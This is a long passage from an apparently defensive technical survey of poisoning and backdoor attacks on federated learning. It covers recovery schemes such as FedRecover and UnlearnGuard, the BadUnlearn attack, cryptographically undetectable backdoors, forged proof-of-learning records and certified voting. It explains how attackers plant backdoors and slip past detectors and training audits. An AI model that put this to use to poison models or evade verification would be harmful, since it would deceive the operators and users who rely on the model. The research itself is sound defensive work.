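The server's operator may not know how many people control the clients. Cao and colleagues point out that malicious clients may be genuine devices that an attacker has taken over or fake ones that the attacker has added. They suggest looking for fakes with methods that use IP addresses, network behaviour and social graphs. These methods can reveal that one person controls many accounts, but not that a real hospital's computer has been compromised.

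A client can also send honest updates throughout the original run and begin its attack when the recovery starts. A detector that examines only the original run would miss such a client, however accurate it was.

### FedRecover with missed attackers

Cao and colleagues tested how FedRecover performs with an imperfect detector. They varied the share of malicious clients the detector missed from zero to half, and separately varied the share of honest clients it wrongly removed over the same range. The missed clients continued an untargeted attack whenever the server requested an update from them.

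FedRecover had almost the same test error as retraining from scratch with the same clients. It did worse than retraining only with plain averaging, when the detector missed at least 8 of the 20 attackers (40 per cent).

Cao and colleagues attribute the good results to clients computing their own updates in only about 222 of 2,000 rounds. This can be only part of the explanation, because in the other rounds the server estimates a missed attacker's update from the one it stored, and the attackers in these tests had sent malicious updates in every original round. The trimmed mean probably helped as well. It dropped the 20 largest and 20 smallest values of each parameter, more than enough to exclude 10 missed attackers, whereas plain averaging excludes none.

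They also tried a backdoor attack in which the missed clients sent stronger updates to make up for the clients the server had removed. With the trimmed mean, this raised the test error slightly, but the attack success rate remained low.

A recovered model can match a retrained one and still be bad if an attacker who escaped detection has damaged both. The tests also used an untargeted attack designed to damage ordinary training. Cao and colleagues considered this attack "already optimal during recovery" and left attacks designed for the whole process of training, detection and recovery to future work.

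### Attackers who wait for the recovery

In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, Wang and colleagues studied such an attack, BadUnlearn, which aims to keep the recovered model close to the poisoned one. They started from the same poisoned MNIST models as in their replay tests. The server removed all 20 original malicious clients and ran FedRecover with the other 80, 16 of which (20 per cent) attacked the recovery. Wang and colleagues suggest that such clients could escape detection by behaving honestly until then.

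The table shows the percentage of test images misclassified when the original run had suffered an untargeted attack.

| Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | Retraining, no attackers left | FedRecover, no attackers left | FedRecover under BadUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 23 | 5 | 5 | 24 |
| Median | 41 | 7 | 11 | 39 |
| Trimmed mean | 20 | 6 | 15 | 23 |

BadUnlearn raised the error back to roughly its level before the recovery. The older untargeted attack, which Cao and colleagues had considered optimal, produced errors of only 6, 15 and 16 per cent when the same number of clients used it during the recovery. BadUnlearn had almost no effect if nobody had attacked the original run, presumably because there was no damage to preserve.

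After a backdoor attack on the original run, FedRecover with plain averaging reduced the attack success rate from 99 per cent to zero when no attackers remained. Under BadUnlearn, the rate after recovery was 98 per cent, but the error on ordinary images was only 4 per cent, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the recovery had worked.

The corresponding success rates were 2 per cent for the median and 3 per cent for the trimmed mean. With both rules, the original attack had succeeded on only 1 per cent of triggered images, so the model had hardly any backdoor to preserve. These results are therefore not evidence that robust aggregation protects a recovery from backdoors.

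Even when the attackers knew only their own updates and not the server's aggregation rule, FedRecover's error was 22, 38 and 23 per cent. More elaborate aggregation rules did not solve the problem. With FLAME, which can also detect malicious clients, the recovered model was worse than the poisoned one, with an error of 21 per cent compared with 6 per cent.

Wang and colleagues report retraining results only for the case without attackers, so their tests do not show whether FedRecover is more vulnerable than retraining from scratch with the same 80 clients.

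Attackers can also exploit the decision to start a recovery. *FedUP* (2025) warns that malicious clients may trigger repeated recoveries so that training never finishes. *BadFU* (2025) examines how a client can plant a backdoor by asking for its data to be deleted, and considers both servers that retrain from scratch and servers that use a shortcut.

### UnlearnGuard

Wang and colleagues propose a defence called UnlearnGuard, the variant of FedRecover mentioned in the previous section. It uses a different rule for when to ask a client for an exact update. All clients compute exact updates in the first five rounds. After that, the server compares each estimate with the updates it stored for that client in the same round and the previous five.

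In the first version, UnlearnGuard-Dist, the server accepts an estimate if its distance from each of these stored updates is no more than the greatest distance between any two of them. Suppose a model has one parameter and a client's stored updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. The greatest distance between any two is 0.3, so the server would accept an estimate of 1.15, which is at most 0.25 from any stored update. It would reject 1.3, which is 0.4 from the lowest, and ask the client for an exact update instead.

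The second version, UnlearnGuard-Dir, is meant to compare directions, and it rescales an accepted estimate to the median length of the stored updates. The table gives the test errors in per cent after an untargeted attack on the original run.

| Aggregation rule | Dist, no attackers left | Dist under BadUnlearn | Dir, no attackers left | Dir under BadUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
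| Median | 14 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 12 | 14 | 6 | 6 |

BadUnlearn thus had little effect on either version, and the backdoor's success rate was at most 1 per cent. Both versions also resisted attackers who knew the filtering rule and adapted to it, with errors of at most 16 per cent for Dist and 8 per cent for Dir. All these tests used MNIST.

The reason for this success is less clear. The filter checks the server's own estimate. If the estimate fails, the client sends an exact update, which the server in the published algorithm passes to the aggregation rule without a similar check. UnlearnGuard therefore seems to protect the model mainly by giving clients fewer chances to attack, but the paper does not report how often the server asked for exact updates.

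The printed condition for the Dir version also cannot work as described. The server accepts an estimate if the estimate's greatest cosine similarity to any stored update is no more than the greatest similarity between two stored updates. But the formula lets the server compare a stored update with itself, which gives the maximum similarity of 1, so every estimate passes. If the experiments used this condition, clients computed exact updates in only 5 of the 2,000 rounds.

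Both versions also rely on the client's stored updates being honest. That is reasonable if the attacker waited until the recovery to attack. But if the detector missed a client who attacked the original run, the filter compares the estimate with malicious updates and may accept it because it resembles them.

### What UnlearnGuard's theorem leaves out

Wang and colleagues say that UnlearnGuard is provably robust against BadUnlearn, but their theorem assumes "effective detection of all malicious clients", and its proof treats every exact update as the true gradient of a strongly convex loss. In the BadUnlearn tests, 16 of the 80 clients broke this assumption. The theorem gives the same bound as FedRecover's.

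A single dishonest client can make the bound false. Suppose the server's estimates are perfect and both runs start from the same model, so the theorem implies that the two models stay identical. If one of 80 equally weighted clients adds 80 to one entry of its update in the first round of the recovery, that entry of the average changes by 1 and the model shifts by the learning rate η. If that client behaves honestly in the comparison run, the two models are then η apart. A larger false entry would separate them further.

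UnlearnGuard's resistance to BadUnlearn is therefore an experimental result. The theorem covers a recovery in which nobody attacks.

### A guarantee that allows for attackers

Robust aggregation theory supports a weaker guarantee that allows some clients to be malicious. Let n′ be the number of clients in the recovery and f′ the largest number of them that may be malicious. Suppose the clients compute an exact update in every round, the server uses an (f′, κ)-robust rule, the remaining honest clients satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, and κB² < 1. Then the convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues applies to the recovery with the same error floor as before, κG²/(1 − κB²).

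The proof depends only on the updates malicious clients send during the recovery, so it holds whether or not they attacked the original run. As in ordinary training, the theorem supports only claim (1), a good solution for honest clients.

The table shows the theory's results for the hypothetical run before and after the server removes 12 attackers and 5 honest clients. The limits for any method already include their factor of ¼.

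| | 20 malicious of 100 | 8 malicious of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any method, B² = 0 | 0.083 G² | 0.030 G² |
| Limit for any method, B² = 2 | 0.25 G² | 0.039 G² |
| Proved floor, trimmed mean, B² = 0 | 2.67 G² | 0.80 G² |
| Proved floor, trimmed mean, B² = 1 | none | 4.05 G² |
| B² at which every method loses its guarantee | 3 | 8.4 |

Even this imperfect detector lowers the limit by almost two thirds at B² = 0, and it gives the trimmed mean a guarantee at B² = 1, where it previously had none.

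Removing the five honest clients barely changes the first limit, which would be 0.028 G² if they had stayed, with 8 malicious clients among 88. But the bound now describes the average loss of only the remaining 75 honest clients, not all 80. If the five had unusual data, removing them may lower G and so improve the bound, while making the model worse for the people whose data was removed.

The error bound for FedRecover needs an extra term because the server estimates most updates. Suppose each honest client's estimated update is within a distance E of its exact one. If B = 0, the aggregate is then within √κ·G + (1 + √κ)·E of the honest average, by the triangle inequality, and the error floor is the square of this distance. This result directly extends the theorem but has not been published. For the trimmed mean with 8 malicious clients among 83, an estimation error of E = G/2 raises the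 floor from 0.80 G² to about 3.4 G². Nobody has proved a useful limit on E for neural networks.

### If the operator guesses f′ wrongly

The operator does not know that 8 attackers remain, so it has to choose a cap for the aggregation rule. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what happens if the cap is wrong. If it is too low, training can diverge, even on simple losses. If it is too high, training still works, but for B = 0 no (cap, κ)-robust rule can guarantee a floor below

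cap/(n′ − f′ − cap) · G²

With 20 attackers among 100 clients and the cap correctly set to 20, the worst-case figure is 0.33 G². After the operator removes 17 clients, 8 of the remaining 83 are malicious. Lowering the cap to 8 reduces the figure to 0.12 G², but leaving it at 20 gives 0.36 G². An operator who removes clients without lowering the cap may therefore gain nothing in the worst case.

In the proof, the loss arises because a rule with a cap of 20 must be able to ignore any 20 clients. If 20 honest clients hold different data from everyone else, the rule may ignore them, even though the actual attackers send honest updates.

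Chen and colleagues also used 16 clients, 4 of which sent random noise, to train a classifier for small colour images. The server used a trimmed mean with different caps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Cap | Very uneven data | Moderately uneven data | Similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| 4 (correct) | 54.6 | 74.2 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.7 | 72.5 | 74.0 |

Setting the cap one too low did far more harm than setting it three too high. An unsure operator should therefore set the cap above their best guess, although doing so is harmful when clients' data differ greatly.

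The cap must also hold in every round. If the server asks only a few clients at a time, it may pick mostly malicious ones. If it picks 8 of the 83 clients at random each round, at least half of those picked will be malicious in about one round in 440, or two or three times in a recovery of 1,200 rounds. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) addresses this by having the server combine the new momenta from the clients it has picked with the last ones it stored for everyone else, so that malicious clients supply only a minority of the momenta it aggregates. In the paper's experiments with 20 per cent malicious clients and 10 per cent participation, this worked in cases where existing methods failed.

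### Who could vouch for f′

The operator cannot get a reliable value of f′ from the detector. Researchers measured its miss rate on attacks they chose, and that rate gives no information about clients who have not attacked yet.

An organisation that checks identities could confirm that the 83 clients belong to 83 different hospitals. This would prevent one attacker from registering 50 fake hospitals, but someone must still judge how many real ones might be compromised. If the hospitals allow it, an auditor could visit some of them and recompute past updates from the original records. The auditor could then check the work as well as a data-centre operator could, but only for the hospitals and rounds it examined, and it would need access to private data.

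A service with millions of phones has no such auditor. Its operator could estimate how many genuine devices an attacker could take over, but f′ would then be an assumption about the attacker's resources. Trusted hardware can confirm that a device ran the right program, but not that its training data were genuine.

### Trusted data instead of an honest majority

Several recent methods avoid the need for f′ by giving the server its own trusted data. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) presents BANT, in which the server tries each client's update separately and measures how much it lowers the loss on a trusted dataset. The server gives more weight to updates that lower the loss more and ignores those that raise it. The malicious clients may be a majority and may change from round to round, as long as at least one client is honest in each round. BANT therefore allows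 for clients that turn malicious when the recovery begins.

For convex losses and a small learning rate, Molodtsov and colleagues prove an error floor of about 3δ₁ plus a term that shrinks as the trusted dataset grows, where δ₁ bounds the squared difference between any honest client's gradient and the honest average. The proportion of honest clients affects only how quickly training reaches the floor. This is a great advantage when most clients are malicious, but the floor is no lower when only a few are. With 8 attackers among 83 clients and B = 0, the trimmed mean has a lower proved floor, 0.80 G², because δ₁ is then at least as large as the average squared difference among the honest clients.

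The method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) needs only an honest server and one honest client. The paper suggests that a trusted client could temporarily act as the server, which might suit a group of hospitals that trust one member. The server measures the loss of each submitted model on the trusted data, splits the models into low-loss and high-loss groups, and averages the low-loss group. If it kept only the model with the lowest loss, that model would do at least as well on the trusted data as the average honest one.

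The method assumes that honest clients have data similar to the server's. A hospital with unusual patients could be placed in the high-loss group. The server also always forms two groups, even if every client is honest. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) allows the server's dataset to be small, synthetic or differently distributed. It uses a model trained on this dataset to filter out harmful updates, so that honest clients can become the majority among those whose updates pass.

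Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, prove a result for a related method that does not require convexity. The server calculates a gradient on its trusted data and gives more weight to updates that point the same way. Let g₀ be this trusted gradient and g the honest average. The theorem assumes that for every model

‖g₀ − g‖² ≤ η₀ + η₁‖g‖²

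where η₁ is below 1. With a small learning rate and no compression of the updates, the error floor is 2η₀/(1 − η₁). Heterogeneity among the clients no longer contributes to it.

But the server could ignore the clients and train only on its own data. If it reached a point where g₀ is zero, the same assumption would give ‖g‖² ≤ η₀/(1 − η₁), which is half the floor in the theorem. The guarantee is therefore not a reason to involve the clients, and any benefit from their data has to be shown by experiments. The operator also cannot verify η₀, since measuring it would require the honest average gradient.

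In tests on small colour images with 10 clients, the method of Shestakov and colleagues reached 86 per cent accuracy when 60 per cent of clients trained on false labels, compared with 28 per cent for plain averaging. When the same proportion used the small-bias attack of Baruch and colleagues, it reached only 54 per cent, while the best competing method reached 90 per cent. The main comparison did not include a backdoor attack.

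Trusted data may give little protection against a backdoor, as the two-parameter model a·x + b·z shows. Suppose 75 honest and 8 malicious clients start from a = b = 0, and the trusted and honest data both have z = 0 and a correct answer of 1. The trusted gradient and every honest update are (−1, 0). The attackers send (−1, −0.9), which points largely in the same direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, the method gives the attackers about 9 per cent of the total weight, and b rises to 0.008 in one round. The trigger z = 1,000 then moves the prediction by about 8, and a change of 5 is enough to count as bad behaviour. This does not show up in the loss on the trusted data, because that loss does not depend on b.

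## Checking the finished model and its training record

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical run went back to round 800 and retrained with the 83 clients from the previous section, 8 of them malicious. The operator now has a finished model and perhaps a record of how the server produced it. It can test the model's behaviour or check whether the recorded steps followed the rules.

### Accuracy, known triggers and membership tests

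Accuracy on fresh data supports claim (1), that the model is good for honest clients, as long as the test data resemble theirs. It reveals very little about backdoors. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports a classifier of blood-cell images that was 98 per cent accurate both with and without a backdoor. The trigger worked on 96 per cent of images in the backdoored version, but it also appeared to work on 19 per cent in the clean version, so testers need a clean model for comparison to interpret such a rate.

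Adding more test data hardly helps. If one in a million ordinary inputs contains the trigger, a test set of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one.

The attack success rate supports claim (4), but only for the trigger tested. Researchers still use it to judge new defences. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) evaluates a defence on 40 backdoored models that write text by filling in hidden words. The triggers all worked at least 87 per cent of the time. The evaluation measured the success rate before and after the defence was applied, along with the quality of answers to clean prompts.

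Passing such a test is little evidence that the model has no other triggers. Suppose the earlier model had a third parameter, giving a·x + b·z + c·u, where u is also zero in all honest data. The operator has caught an input with z = 1,000 and confirms that b is now zero. If the attackers also used u and c is 9, setting u to 1,000 still moves the prediction by 9,000, and no test of z would detect this.

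Some tools search for unknown triggers. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign inputs to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an unusually small change. The method works well for small patches but can miss triggers spread over the whole image. Passing the test supports claim (4) only for the kinds of trigger the tool can find.

Membership inference attacks, like those in the tests of Rewind-to-Delete, are relevant to claim (3), certified unlearning, but a failed attack cannot establish a certificate. A successful attack is weak evidence against one, since in those tests an attack also succeeded against a model retrained without the removed people. These attacks also require the removed examples, which a federated server doesn't have. In the attack on Krum, the malicious clients sent made-up numbers, so there may be no examples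 to test.

Claim (2) is that the recovered model is close to the retrained model. An operator can measure that closeness only by retraining, and would then not need the recovered model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests cannot rule out every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

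A backdoor can be defined as a pair of algorithms. The first trains a classifier and also outputs a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at whether a classifier came from the first algorithm or from honest training. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for testers who can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds for testers who can also read every parameter.

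The black-box construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures, but anyone can check them. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. In a loan application, the signature could be hidden in the last digits of the numbers. A checking routine runs alongside the original classifier and overrides its answer whenever the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The proof requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

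Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one, so an operator who recovered some after an attack could test the model on those but could not generate more. The construction does not hide the checking routine from someone who reads the parameters.

The white-box construction applies to a network with one hidden layer of cosine functions:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

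An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that adding a secret vector s to the input shifts every cosine by about half a period. For example, cos(2π · 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π · 0.6) is −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the answer does too. Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as certain problems of finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, and much of post-quantum cryptography relies on such problems being hard.

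Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether random data vary slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

Both white-box constructions apply to simple networks with a random hidden layer. In the cosine network, the trigger is easy to copy because subtracting an original input from its triggered version reveals s. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an adversary without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as strong. The hidden backdoor therefore gives its owner no special power.

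Their own construction does give its owner such power. It covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The attacker knows a vector z for which x and x + z produce almost the same output, whatever x is. Every network of this type has such pairs of inputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can find them efficiently. If the matrix compresses n inputs to m numbers, the distributions of honest and backdoored networks differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so a tester can't distinguish them better than that even with unlimited computing power.

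*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers of the kinds used in practice. The attack adds a small hidden signal to the final layers and covers it with random noise. If sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient test can distinguish the result from the clean model with only the noise added. The trigger worked more than 93 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, and Neural Cleanse and two other detectors did little better than guessing. But accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and an operator with a record of the model's earlier accuracy might notice the larger drops.

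The attackers in these papers control the training or the finished parameters. A malicious client has comparable power under plain averaging if it knows the other clients' updates, but usually less under robust aggregation.

Retraining may not remove a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add one layer to any network so that it computes the same function but has a zero gradient for every loss, so gradient descent never changes the network. A client cannot add layers, but someone who supplies the operator's starting model can.

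*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if information about the trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the model must learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from others. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by running the same training. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked well and resisted reconstruction.

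The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative triggered inputs, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. It also excludes backdoors planted directly in the parameters or through the randomness of training. A federated client can send any numbers as its update, so it can plant a backdoor without tampering with labels.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) relies on the idea that a model may be wrong on inputs chosen by an attacker but must be right on most ordinary inputs to pass an accuracy test.

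Suppose the correct answer is 2x for x between 0 and 10, and the attacker has made the model answer 50 at x = 3. To find the answer at 3, the user instead queries the model at two random points, say 5 and 8, and gets 10 and 16. The straight line through these answers gives 6 at x = 3, which is correct. If the attacker has also corrupted a few other points, the user can repeat this with new pairs and take the median.

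In higher dimensions, the user draws two random points on a line through the input, chosen so that each point alone looks like an ordinary random input. The attacker cannot have corrupted many such points without lowering the model's accuracy. The number of queries does not depend on the number of dimensions n, and the user needs no training data. But extrapolating from these points to the input magnifies errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the truth, the basic theorem requires most of the model's answers to be within δ/(20n). With 1,000 dimensions, most of the model's answers must be 20,000 times as accurate as the final answer.

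A second method produces a whole clean model when the correct answers depend mainly on a limited number of simple patterns, as in shallow decision trees. It uses the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from fresh data, so the attacker's choice of model has almost no influence on the result.

These guarantees support a strong form of claim (4) that covers every trigger at once and assumes nothing about the model except its accuracy, which can be measured. The other assumptions concern the data, for example that correct answers are nearly linear and that inputs are spread evenly over a known region. Photographs and medical records generally do not meet them. The method also cannot help with the trigger z = 1,000, which lies outside the region that honest data come from.

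A simpler approach is smoothing, where the user averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this can neutralise triggers much smaller than the added noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can get around this by using a larger trigger or by corrupting every answer near a chosen input. The 2024 method avoids the second problem by querying points far from that input.

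### Replaying parts of the training record

If testing cannot settle the question, an operator can check how training produced the model. SCOUT repeats selected calculations during training in a data centre. An outside auditor usually arrives after training and so needs a record of it.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed such a record. The trainer saves the model every k steps, along with the settings and the list of examples used. The verifier loads a saved model W(t), repeats the next k steps and accepts the result W′(t+k) if

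‖W′(t+k) − W(t+k)‖ < δ

The tolerance δ is necessary because different chips round numbers differently. Jia and colleagues intended the scheme for settling disputes over who trained a model and for checking untrusted workers in distributed training.

The verifier saves time by checking only the largest changes to the model in each pass through the data. Suppose someone cheats by joining the beginning of one genuine record to the end of another, which creates a single large jump. Checking the largest change would find the jump immediately, while one random check in a pass of 390 steps would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

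Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that a cheat can exploit both the tolerance and the selection rule. If the verifier always checks the largest changes, the cheat can include a few large, genuine ones and falsify the rest. They forged records with much less computation than training requires. They also reviewed an earlier attack that moved the model in steps too small for the verifier to notice. It worked with 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10 per cent, but failed in their tests with 10 steps and a tolerance of 1 per cent. More frequent checkpoints therefore help, but they require more storage.

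Even a small tolerance can allow a backdoor, as in the two-parameter model with b = 0.01. Fang and colleagues conclude that designing a provably robust version of the scheme requires a better theory of how training behaves.

Newer systems at least make the selection of segments to check unpredictable. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer commits to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data by publishing a short hash of them. The system then picks the segments using a random number that did not exist when the trainer committed, such as the hash of the next block in a public ledger. The trainer can delete the checkpoints that are not needed to check those segments. *OVIG* (2026) also replays intervals between committed states, and includes the optimiser state in each commitment.

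A successful replay also doesn't prove that the operator did not use certain data. Thudi and colleagues found that different batches can produce matching gradients, so a trainer who has kept the old model can replace every batch in the record that contained the unwanted example with one that did not. A verifier who replays the altered record finds only small errors, like those expected from different hardware. Thudi and colleagues suggest using cryptographically verified computation to prove that the trainer carried out the unlearning.

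### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that makes such records much cheaper to produce. It works as follows for each update:

1. The system records short fingerprints of the model, the optimiser state and the batch of data before the update.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new model and optimiser state.
3. It uses everything recorded so far to draw a pseudorandom number, which selects 1 per cent of updates for replay.
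4. If it selects the update, it repeats the calculation with the declared program and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can change an earlier entry unnoticed.

The trainer commits to the result of an update before learning whether the system will check it. The model's fingerprint comes from multiplying each parameter matrix by a fixed, narrower random matrix. A change that leaves this fingerprint the same must affect many parameters, so it is harder to hide from spot checks.

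In tests with a 1 per cent replay rate, the system almost always detected added, removed or substituted training data when the amount was large enough for effective poisoning. With the system, training a language model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

Detection is much less likely when there are few bad updates. If each update independently has a 1 per cent chance of being replayed, and replay always exposes a bad update, cheating in 300 updates goes undetected with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Cheating in one update goes undetected 99 per cent of the time, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one round to plant a backdoor.

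The paper proves a much weaker guarantee than these detection rates. In the worst case, every change the attacker makes leaves the fingerprint the same, so a replay can catch it only through the exact comparison of one randomly chosen parameter. If such a change must affect at least 1,000 of 2 billion parameters, the proved chance of catching it is 0.01 × 1,000/2,000,000,000, or 1 in 200 million per update. Over a million bad updates, the guaranteed chance of detection is only 0.5 per cent.

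Real attackers may be unable to exploit this gap. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a finished model with 100 million parameters without changing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint revealed every alteration that meaningfully changed the model's output. This result is encouraging, but they tested only one kind of attack on a small model.

The system also depends on the trainer being unable to tamper with the program that signs the records. In the fast version, obfuscated code protects this program. An AI agent spent eight hours trying to forge a record and failed, but Liu and Sharma did not commission a full professional security audit.

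The paper makes no claim about the starting model. A valid record of the 1,200 rounds after round 800 would therefore show how the operator retrained, but not whether the checkpoint was clean. Only a record that began at round 1 would also cover the earlier training.

The trainer also supplies the random numbers used in training. An attacker can plant the white-box backdoor in the cosine network by tampering only with these numbers, while following the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore recommend that the verifier supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it sampled them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly.

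If a complete and trustworthy record showed that the operator had retrained from a fresh random model without the excluded clients, claims (2) and (3) would hold, because the recovery would be retraining from scratch. Claims (1) and (4) would still depend on the remaining clients.

### What clients could prove about their updates

A federated server could use a record like this to show that it combined the updates correctly, but the clients would have to prove their own calculations.

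A client could commit to its dataset by publishing a hash, which fixes the data without revealing them. In each round, it would send its update with a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the agreed program on the committed data. The proof would reveal nothing else about the data. Secure hardware could provide similar assurance with less computation, but the server would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering.

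Zero-knowledge proofs are still slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 2 billion parameters would take about three minutes per update.

Such proofs would stop many of the attacks described earlier, because a client could no longer reverse its gradient, multiply it by 100 or add a small bias. But it could still commit to false data. For example, the malicious clients in the attack on Krum sent (0, −0.9). At a = 1 and b = 0, they could get exactly this update by honestly running the program on one invented record with x = 0, z = 1 and a correct answer of 0.9. The proof would be valid, and Krum would still select the update.

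The proof limits the damage because the error on the invented record shrinks as b approaches 0.9, and so does the update. After 100 rounds b is about 0.9, whereas it reached 9 when the attackers could send anything. But the trigger z = 1,000 still moves the prediction by 900.

Client-side proofs would also bring federated attacks closer to the case Kaneko studied, since attackers could influence the model only through data. His theorem would still not cover attacks that use training inputs specially designed around a secret trigger.

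No calculation can show that a hospital's records describe real patients. A laboratory could sign its results as it produces them, but the server would then have to trust the laboratory.

### Certifying predictions by majority vote

Another approach is to assume that some clients may be malicious and certify individual predictions instead of the model. *FLCert*, by Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model with each group, and takes a vote among the models.

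Suppose the operator divides the 83 clients into 20 groups of four or five, without regard to how they behave, and trains one model per group. For one input, 19 models predict class A and one predicts class B. A malicious client can affect only its own group's model, so 8 malicious clients can switch at most 8 votes from A to B, and A would still win by 11 to 9. Nine switched votes would produce a tie, so the certificate covers up to 8 malicious clients.

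The same argument works if the attackers have already influenced the vote. Replacing their 8 models with honest ones could change at most 8 votes, so an entirely honest vote would have chosen A too. The operator does not need to know who the attackers are, what updates they sent or what trigger they used. The proof does not depend on the shape of the loss, so it applies to neural networks of any size.

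Using more groups makes it easier to obtain a certificate, but each model then learns from fewer clients.

| Groups | Clients per group | Most attackers any vote can tolerate | Votes needed to tolerate 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 or 9 | 4 | impossible |
| 20 | 4 or 5 | 9 | 19 (95%) |
| 40 | 2 or 3 | 19 | 29 (73%) |
| 83 | 1 | 41 | 50 (60%) |

With little data, the models make more mistakes. If the clients' data differ greatly, the models also disagree more often, so fewer predictions can be certified. In an earlier version of the method, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) certified correct predictions for 88 per cent of MNIST test images with 20 malicious clients among 1,000, or 2 per cent, compared with almost 10 per cent here.

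A certificate shows that the attackers did not change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. The certificate supports claim (4) only for individual inputs. At least 12 of the 20 models come from groups without an attacker. If at least 11 of those give the correct answer on an input with an unknown trigger, the vote is correct whatever the other models do. The operator still has to assume that there are at most 8 malicious clients, as it did when choosing a cap for robust aggregation.

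Rollback produces a single, usually more accurate model that learns from all 83 clients, but it provides no comparable protection against the 8 missed attackers. The vote requires running 20 models for every prediction. For the full guarantee, the operator must also train those models from scratch, because if they all started from the round-800 checkpoint, any earlier contamination could affect every vote. Training from scratch requires each client to compute 2,000 updates for its group's model, compared with 1,200 after a rollback.

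Dividing the clients into groups greatly reduces the computation needed for later recoveries. If the operator identifies another attacker in a group of four, it retrains that group's model with the remaining three clients. This takes 6,000 updates, compared with 98,400 for another rollback to round 800 with 82 clients. Thudi and colleagues describe an unlearning method called SISA that uses the same idea. It divides a central dataset into separate parts and, after a deletion, retrains only the model trained on the affected part.

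Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, certify predictions without dividing the clients. In every round, the server shortens the list of parameters to a maximum length ρ and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each one. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the model and takes a vote among them. The proof compares a run that contains an attack with one that does not. Noise makes the two models harder to tell apart, and each honest round after the attack multiplies the bound on their difference by

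2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For ρ = 3σ, this factor is 0.9973, so 1,200 honest rounds reduce the bound to about 4 per cent of its original value. For ρ = 5σ, they reduce it by less than 0.1 per cent.

This much noise would overwhelm a large network. With a million parameters, the noise has a length of about 1,000σ, more than 300 times the model's maximum length when ρ = 3σ. The certificate also holds only if the attack is limited in size and every later round is honest. In the hypothetical recovery, the 8 missed attackers can keep sending malicious updates until the last round, so it would not apply.
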